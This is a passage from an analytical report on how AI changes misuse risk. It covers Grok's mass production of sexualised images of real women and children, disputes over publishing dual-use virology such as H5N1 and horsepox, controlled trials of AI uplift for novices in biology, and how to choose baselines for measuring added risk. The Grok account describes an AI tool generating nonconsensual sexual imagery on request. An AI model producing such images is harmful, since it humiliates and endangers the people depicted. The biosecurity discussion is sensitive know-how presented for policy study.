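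Other counts support the scale of this estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of another 20,000 images. About 81% of those people appeared to be women, which puts the share of images showing women in minimal clothing at roughly 43%, close to the Times's 41%.

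These totals are not counts of victims. The Center's definition included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the estimates don't separate images of real people who had refused consent from other images. Users may also have altered the same person's photographs many times. But even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million were images of women who had not agreed to them, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture and may do more harm, but that collection had taken years to build.

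Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish AI tools that a specialist has to adapt before they can do a particular kind of harm from tools that can do it as soon as they reach the public. Their forum data include an example of the first kind. In spring 2023, a user who had built an image model with three partners was selling fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90. At the bulk price, 1.8 million pictures would have cost about $1.5 million. Customers also had to find the forum and trust a stranger with their money. On X, anyone with an account could get an altered picture for free until 8 January.

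A tool that needs specialist work can still cause severe harm. Europol reports that police are finding more AI-generated sexual images of children, and Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that offenders retrain open image models to produce them. Having to adapt a tool mainly limits how many people take part, and does little to stop determined people who are willing to learn.

### Why the outcomes differed

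Unlike beginners on the forums, most people on X did not already have a tool that worked, or at least had never looked for one. "Nudifying" apps existed before Grok, but with Grok people no longer had to find an app, pay for it or post the result separately, and the tool was directly below the photographs of possible victims. The gain was therefore small for people who already used such an app and large for the far greater number who did not.

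A faked image does its harm as soon as somebody posts it. When someone used Grok to humiliate a woman on X, Grok's reply posted the image publicly, so the user had nothing left to do. A fraudster with a perfect script still needs a victim who will pay and a way to keep the money, so those steps may limit fraud even when the writing improves.

Criminals who send more scam messages also compete for the same victims. Forum users complained that automation had made the public more suspicious and lowered what each scam earned. People who make faked images don't compete in this way. A second person can harm the same woman again, or harm somebody else, and doesn't need to earn anything from it. Many of those who used Grok to make such images probably did so out of curiosity or spite, or because others were doing it, and would never have paid a stranger on a forum for one.

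Publicity contributed to the surge as well as ease of use. Grok was already making images in the nine days before the surge, but on 31 December one of the most-followed people on the site publicized the tool. A less prominent tool that was equally easy to use might have spread much more slowly, so it is hard to say how much of the 14-fold increase came from the tool itself.

The restrictions that followed give some evidence about how price affects use. On 8 January, X limited image requests on the site to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The price was low for anyone determined to harass someone, so most who stopped were probably casual users. However, the public had also turned against the practice by then, and some users may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, which still let people make sexual images in private, where the reporters could not count them.

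### Before the most capable agents

The forum threads end on 10 December 2025, before the most capable AI agents existed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview four months later, and the PaperCut campaign took place in late summer 2026. Hughes and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period up to the end of 2025 and say that something new could change the situation in 2026. They expected criminal markets for agents to appear once ordinary businesses had learned to automate whole jobs with them.

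Better agents could change the result, especially for novices. Beginners preferred scripts partly because they couldn't tell what was wrong with a chatbot's code. An agent that tests and repairs its own work removes much of that difficulty, and it can attempt attacks for which nobody has written a script. It would still add little where an existing script does the whole job. Criminals may also be slow to change their habits, as Saxe found with earlier AI tools.

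In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers tell industry "don't panic yet". They are more worried about businesses and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals with little skill could attack in new ways. That would create more easy targets even if criminals never used AI themselves.

Repeating the search on threads from 2026 would show whether beginners have begun to choose agents over scripts. Prices could also help. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for faked nudes as a rough measure of how well safety controls work, since few customers will pay for something they can easily get free. Researchers could also track prices for exploits and other criminal services, where a sudden fall would be an early sign that customers no longer needed the seller.

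## Disputes over publishing dangerous biology

Biology's main publication disputes concern dual-use research, meaning work whose results could help people either protect health or damage it. Researchers can count exploits and faked images, but nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of the papers at the centre of these disputes, so editors and officials have had to judge the risks of publishing without a record of past harm. People have repeatedly argued that the information was already available, but they have meant different things by that.

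### From mousepox to the 1918 virus

The editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* dates the worry to around the turn of the century and lists a 2001 paper on mousepox, a mouse virus, among the first examples. In that paper, published in the Journal of Virology, Australian researchers reported an unexpected experimental result, which critics feared somebody might apply to a human virus. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, wrote to the journal that specialists could have predicted the result from earlier work. If so, specialists learned little from the paper, but the researchers could also have considered the danger before they started. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) use the case to argue that existing security methods in biology are poorly suited to dangerous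 information.

In 2002, Eckard Wimmer's group in New York reported in Science that it had made poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence. Wimmer presented the work as a warning about what was already possible. The geneticist Craig Venter called it irresponsible, and members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal.

In 2005, Nature published the last part of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, and Science published an account of the virus's reconstruction. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel advising the US government, had unanimously supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the New York Times that releasing the genome was foolish. Scientists had been publishing it in pieces since 1997, so the last piece could look like a small addition even though it completed the genome.

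Supporters relied more on the benefits. Thiel (2018) argues in *Synthetic viruses* that the recovered virus helped researchers understand what makes a pandemic strain dangerous.

### The milk-supply analysis

Also in 2005, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a mathematical analysis of a hypothetical attack on the American milk supply and submitted it to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The US health department asked the journal not to publish it and called it "a road map for terrorists". The journal held the paper for about a month while the academy met officials, then published it.

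Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, but the department still disagreed. Alberts wrote that anyone could already find on the internet the information a terrorist might use, and that the analysis would help the government and the dairy industry protect the supply.

Alberts may have been right about each fact without answering the objection. A model combines scattered facts and shows which ones matter, so a reader doesn't have to work that out. But the model was also useful to the people protecting the milk. They could have received it privately, but a private warning would have put less pressure on them to act. Supporters of full disclosure make the same argument about software.

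### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted the other to Nature. Both studies reported that an altered form of the virus could spread through the air between mammals.

The board thought the world should know this, because scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could ever spread in that way. But it also thought the details would let others make such a virus. In December it recommended publishing both papers without those details, as NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) recounts.

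Nature and Science agreed in principle to remove details from the H5N1 papers if the US government created a way to share them with the health officials and flu researchers who would still need them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The plan proved unworkable. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) explain in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* that American rules offer little between open publication and official secrecy. Unpublished results fall under export controls, so a scientist may need a licence even to discuss them with a foreign colleague, and many of the people tracking H5N1 worked abroad.

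A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the NSABB considered revised versions of both papers, heard from the authors and received a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further clarifications.

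The majority no longer thought the papers would let anyone cause harm in the near future. It believed the findings could improve monitoring of the virus in animals and people, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries. Kawaoka told Scientific American that the board had come to understand the public-health value better (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

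The six dissenters concluded that the revised Fouchier paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Some of the evidence behind the reversal was classified or unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how far it justified the change.

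The "already available" argument had little to do with the decision. The NSABB noted that both groups had used well-known techniques, but it did so when calling for guidelines on future experiments, not as a reason to publish. Both papers appeared by mid-2012. The day before the board announced its decision, the government had launched a policy for earlier review of the risks of such research, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Both sides on the board also said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings only with people who needed them.

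### Horsepox

The argument mattered much more in the dispute over horsepox, a virus related to smallpox. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus. In 2016, David Evans of the University of Alberta told a WHO committee that his team had made horsepox, which was thought to be extinct, from synthetic DNA.

Synthesizing horsepox virus took six months and $100,000, according to *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus 2018* (Berger, 2024). But KPBS (2018) reported that the team paid the $100,000 to a company for the DNA, so the figure probably leaves out salaries and the laboratory the team already had.

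The journal PLOS ONE published the study in January 2018. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field", Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. The publisher's committee on dual-use research agreed that the team had used known methods, and found no new information that would specifically enable anyone to make smallpox. Thiel, the paper's academic editor, wrote that other scientists had already reported the individual steps.

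Several scientists and health experts had written to the publisher to oppose publication. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called it "a serious mistake", according to ContagionLive's *Orthopoxvirus Synthesis*. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that the research crossed a red line.

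In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argues that even if the horsepox paper was no great technical advance, it was unwise to put the full details in one place. The team had also described its difficulties and how it dealt with them. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, who said the paper contained things "that I wouldn't know how to do". If an expert in a neighbouring field could learn from the paper, only a fairly small group knew the methods well.

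### Whether a proof is new information

The two sides also disagreed about whether it was news that horsepox could be synthesized so cheaply. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, by DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, calls the experiment a demonstration of "already assumed scientific capabilities". Scientists had made a bacterium with a much larger genome in 2010, so specialists had little reason to doubt that horsepox could be synthesized too.

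But the Alberta team said one of its aims was to show that it could be done, which would have been pointless if everyone already knew. Evans could reply that specialists knew but governments didn't, and that would be a fair reason to issue a warning. However, a public warning reaches everybody. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepts that the possibility was "hardly a secret" to people who knew synthetic biology, but points out that news reports then explained it to people who would never have made the connection.

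Showing that something is possible can change what people attempt without teaching them any technique. Suppose a group will fund a difficult project only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 50%. Its scientists estimate 30%, then learn that another team has succeeded at something similar and raise their estimate to 60%, so the group funds the project. If their first estimate had been 55%, the group would have funded it without the news. Nobody measured what potential attackers believed before the horsepox announcement, so the size of this effect is unknown.

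Newspapers and journals had covered the experiment since 2017, so by January 2018 people already knew it had worked, and the paper mainly added the methods. The announcement may have done more harm than the publication, or neither may have done much.

Inglesby rejects the argument that such work is justified because it shows something is possible, since the same argument would justify creating a new pandemic risk just to prove that the risk exists. The other stated benefit was a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for it weak and the business case weaker. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already had a natural horsepox sample and said it would have shared it. Seth Lederman, a coauthor of the study, told NPR that he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus had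 he known that a natural sample was available. KPBS reported, however, that Evans had tracked that sample down in 2014. If the benefit was as small as Koblentz thinks, even a slight added risk would not have been worth taking.

Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which paid for the work, later announced that it had made a second relative of smallpox. Koblentz observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Another demonstration may have added little by then, but people may also have got used to the idea.

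### Facts, proofs, protocols and services

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from treating four kinds of release as one.

| Release | What people get | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Knowledge that something exists or could happen | A method, skill and materials |
| Proof of feasibility | Knowledge that somebody has done it, and perhaps the cost | A method, skill and materials, but with less doubt about success |
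| Usable protocol | Instructions that a trained person can follow | Skill, materials and equipment |
| Service | Somebody else's work on one or more steps | Money, the provider's approval and the remaining steps |

The NSABB's first plan for H5N1 was to publish the fact and the proof but withhold the protocol. The same approach would not have satisfied critics of the horsepox work, who also objected to publishing the proof. The PLOS committee's reply that the methods were already known addressed only their objection to publishing the protocol.

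A service can matter more than any of the papers because it replaces skill that a reader would otherwise need. The Alberta team, for example, bought its DNA fragments from a company instead of making them. Such a company can check each customer and refuse an order, whereas a journal can't take back an article that people have read.

### Tacit knowledge and the reply

Some scholars think publication adds little risk because much laboratory skill is tacit. DiEuliis and Gronvall write that a paper's methods section describes the path researchers took and is not a step-by-step recipe. They think making smallpox would still require specialised expertise, trial and error, and a long time, which rules out many potential attackers. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached similar conclusions from the history of weapons programmes, where even well-funded teams struggled to reproduce work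 that others had documented.

Noyce and Evans (2018) argue in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that talented scientists don't need a blueprint, and that the work still requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. On this view, publishing the paper helps neither experts, who don't need it, nor novices, who can't use it.

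That leaves out the people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe placed in their "Goldilocks zone". DiEuliis and Gronvall accept that the horsepox paper offers general guidance to experienced people. There may be few such people, but one might be enough to cause a pandemic. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The skill needed to use a published method can also fall over time, while the paper stays public. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years. Lower cost doesn't by itself reduce the skill required, but commercial services can replace some of that skill, and AI models might replace more. A decision to publish based on how hard a method is today may therefore look worse in ten years.

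Tacit knowledge affects only the chance that an attack succeeds, and the sides also disagreed about how much harm a successful attack would do. DiEuliis and Gronvall point out that the United States has enough smallpox vaccine for most of its population. Inglesby replies, in effect, that most countries don't, because a limited number of governments hold most of the world's supply.

Esvelt also objects to relying on earlier publication, because each author who cites a dangerous but public detail makes it slightly easier to find, and these small effects add up. For that reason, he left out citations when discussing hazards that were already online. No one knows how much difference one more citation makes. The same concern applies to search engines and summaries.

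### Tiered access

In October 2025, Science published a paper that used the kind of controlled access the NSABB had wanted in 2012. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations had tested whether the software that DNA companies use to screen orders would recognise AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins. They found weaknesses, told the companies privately and worked with them on fixes before publishing.

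The paper reported its main finding but withheld sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit organisation, reviews requests for access to this material. Access has several tiers, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. This lets researchers check and extend the work without making the details public.

The case was easier than H5N1 in one respect, because the companies could patch their software. Tiered access depends on someone judging applicants well and on approved users keeping the material safe. It can't restrict information that is already public.

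### US policy in 2026

American policy now focuses on what scientists do before they have anything to publish. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, replaces the 2024 oversight policy. It bars federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent. The definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, so officials can consider what a study might teach others as well as what might escape from a laboratory.

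The policy probably wouldn't have stopped the horsepox work, which a private company funded in Canada. It also leaves most publication decisions to journals and only suggests that editors consider stricter review for risky papers. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A government group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

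Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review bodies. The American Society for Microbiology has criticised the banned categories as too broad, arguing that shutting down such research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

A second policy covers services that fill DNA orders. It began in 2010 as voluntary government guidance on screening those orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace a newer framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

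The replacement rules, issued on 5 November 2026, will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in Science. Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether the agency in charge would have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said screening was only one of many measures and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

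The new requirement covers only researchers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to other customers. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials had asked Congress in June to make screening mandatory, in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

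## Trials of AI help for biology tasks

Nobody measured whether the horsepox paper helped anyone, but researchers can measure how much an AI model helps by comparing people who use it with a control group. Giving the control group internet access directly tests the argument that the information is "already available", because that group can look up everything that is public. If the group with AI does no better, the model has added little for its users on that task.

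Early trials found that language models made little difference. RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2024 that plans for hypothetical biological attacks were not significantly more viable when people wrote them with a language model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants that year and found at most a slight gain that could have been due to chance, according to the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's and the participants did no laboratory work.

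### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

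The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Three were "core" tasks, and the researchers chose in advance to use the share of people who completed all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

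| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

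The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the one they had planned. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

### Why so few completions leave room for a sizeable effect

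The main result depends on only nine successful participants, four who used AI and five who used the internet without it. If two of those five had failed and two more AI users had succeeded, the success rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 3.9% without, and AI would have appeared to double the chance of success. Luck could easily cause a change that large.

The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of missing the effect.

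The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At 40%, about 31 AI users would have succeeded, but only four did, so the trial shows that mid-2025 models could not bring novices anywhere near that level in eight weeks. The planned rates also implied that AI would slightly more than double success, and that ratio is still inside the interval. The null result is strong evidence that few novices could do the work even with AI, but much weaker evidence about how much AI helped those few.

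Making a dangerous virus would also be harder than succeeding in the trial. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do each one separately instead of using the product of one in the next. On the other hand, somebody determined to do harm might work longer than eight weeks.

### Bad advice as well as missing skill

One possible explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily convey. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. AI users became less confident in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

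A later analysis found that the models had also given bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choices that people can make entirely on a computer.

Sixty AI users got as far as ordering materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method in their last attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%.

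If all 60 had started with the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better advice alone could have a large effect on a task where mid-2025 models seemed to add nothing.

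Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Novices may still not use the better advice well. In the 2025 trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model a photograph of their work. Measuring how much difference the newer models make requires a new trial, and nobody appears to have published one of similar size.

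### Tasks on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they did all the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. It reported that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made novices as capable as experts.

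The results probably differ from the laboratory trial's because a model can answer a written question by itself, so the novice only has to pass the answer on, while in a laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, which suggests that the novices often ignored good answers or made them worse. Better models can't explain the difference between the two studies, because both used models from mid-2025.

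One of the eight sets is more relevant to the "already available" argument. On that set the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI gave no advantage because nobody had to search for it. If they are right, part of the AI group's gain on the other sets came from finding public information that novices could not find themselves. However, the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result may have another cause.

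### Trained biologists

Anthropic ran a smaller trial with people who had doctoral-level training in biology but no experience with weapons. It reported the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety that it published with the model in April 2026. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. The 12 who used a version of the model without its safeguards averaged 0.64 out of 1, and the six who had only the internet averaged 0.37.

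Anthropic calls this difference significant, but the control group had only six people. The card also includes 11 biologists who worked without AI in an earlier trial. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives 0.27 as the lowest control score, which apparently belongs to that earlier group. The score with Mythos Preview is 1.7 times as high as 0.37 and 2.4 times as high as 0.27.

Despite the higher scores, none of the plans would have worked if followed exactly. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best plan had two. The improvement would matter most to someone who could recognise and correct the remaining mistakes.

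The biologists may have contributed little. Five plans the model wrote without them averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the plans people wrote with its help. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect plan would be hard for experts to carry out.

In September 2026 the company reported a more recent exercise in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It paired five biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. They scored slightly higher than the others, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert team beat one expert team on every measure.

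The exercise suggests that AI can make up for much of the difference between a general biologist and a specialist, at least in written work. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model added. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It criticises the company for relying on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not publishing any outside check of its biological and chemical testing.

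### Whether novices or trained people matter more

Most of these trials concern novices, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 novices for every trained biologist, and the same tiny share of each group wants to start a pandemic. Novices would be the greater danger unless a trained person was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. The gap could well be that large today, because a novice's chance of completing every step is probably close to zero. Multiplying such a small chance by 1.4 adds very little risk, but a model that raised it to one in 1,000 would add a great deal.

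People who worry more about trained users reply that these users will benefit first, because they may lack only one or two pieces of a procedure and can tell when the model is wrong. In its September tests, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. In OpenAI's 2024 test, accuracy also rose more for experts (0.88 points on a ten-point scale) than for students (0.25 points), although neither gain was statistically significant. The attackers in the best-known cases, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters, also included trained scientists.

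If this view is correct, a trial with novices gives a late warning. By the time AI can help a beginner through the whole process, it may have been helping people with partial training for a year or more. A company that added safeguards only after novices succeeded would then be adding them too late.

Some specialists also doubt that the two groups are so distinct. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks but need years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. They also claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience would protect the public less than people assume.

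The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But few completed the DNA or virus tasks, so many people can evidently learn the basics and still fail at the longer procedure.

Trials with trained people could settle more of this, but they are harder to run. Luca Righetti, a coauthor of the laboratory trial, writes for the evaluation group METR that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained biologists.

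### Forecasts of an outbreak

To connect uplift in a laboratory to risk to the public, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that before the trial ended, the median respondent expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

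The institute also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

Respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

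The forecast covers more than what novices would do with AI. A model that helped beginners that much would probably help trained people too, and the respondents may have allowed for that. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, which a better chatbot for novices might hardly affect. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and stayed the same, the chance of a deliberate outbreak would have nearly quadrupled, from 0.15% to 0.55%.

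These are opinions about a rare event, and respondents disagreed widely at first. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. But if the medians are roughly right, a small change in probability can still matter. Adding 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people adds 400 expected deaths a year.

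Most respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed how often bad advice had held people back, so some might now expect faster progress.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The first such trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models during it. Under this plan, a company would sometimes release a model before anyone knew how much it helped novices, then tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. As METR notes, that works only for reversible releases, which rules out open-weight models.

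## Choosing the baseline and estimating the increase

Most of the biology trials compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a model could choose a different baseline, and that choice can make the same release look harmless or dangerous.

If 1,000 novices attempt a harmful task with a new model and 110 succeed, the increase due to the model depends on how many would have succeeded without it.

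| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes it adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without any such tools | 10 | 100 | 11 times |
| Web search | 50 | 60 | 2.2 times |
| Existing free tools | 80 | 30 | 1.4 times |
| A rival's product | 100 | 10 | 1.1 times |

Each row is correct, but for a different question. The last row comes closest to measuring what this one release changes, provided the rival's product stays available and novices can use it for the task. If the rival's safeguards limited successes to 60 in practice, releasing the new model without safeguards would add 50 successes instead of 10. The first row shows the effect of the technology as a whole, which matters more to a government deciding whether to regulate the industry.

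Web search also changes over time as a baseline. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so people with "only the internet" may be getting help from AI too. As those summaries improve, the measured benefit of a chatbot will shrink even if chatbot users do as well as before.

### Small increases that multiply

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total increase, the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a type of attack causes 100 units of harm a year, and each of ten releases adds 20% to the previous level. Annual harm rises to 120 units after the first release and about 619 after the tenth. A company that refused to release anything adding more than 25% to the previous level would have approved all ten.

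The later releases also add more harm than the earlier ones. The first and tenth releases both increase harm by 20%, but the first adds 20 units and the tenth adds 103, which is more than the total harm at the start.

A limit measured from a fixed starting point avoids this. If the rule capped harm at twice its original level, the fourth release would break it. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model added the same percentage as the three before it, so somebody would have to decide how to divide the permitted increase among developers.

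Comparing a model with its rivals creates a related problem when releases come close together. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and harm rises from 100 to 120 units, as it would have with either model alone. Each company can truthfully say that harm would still be 120 without its model. By that test neither release added any harm, although together they added 20 units.

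Real increases needn't follow this pattern. Defences may improve between releases, and a second tool that speeds up the same step may add little.

### California's SB 53

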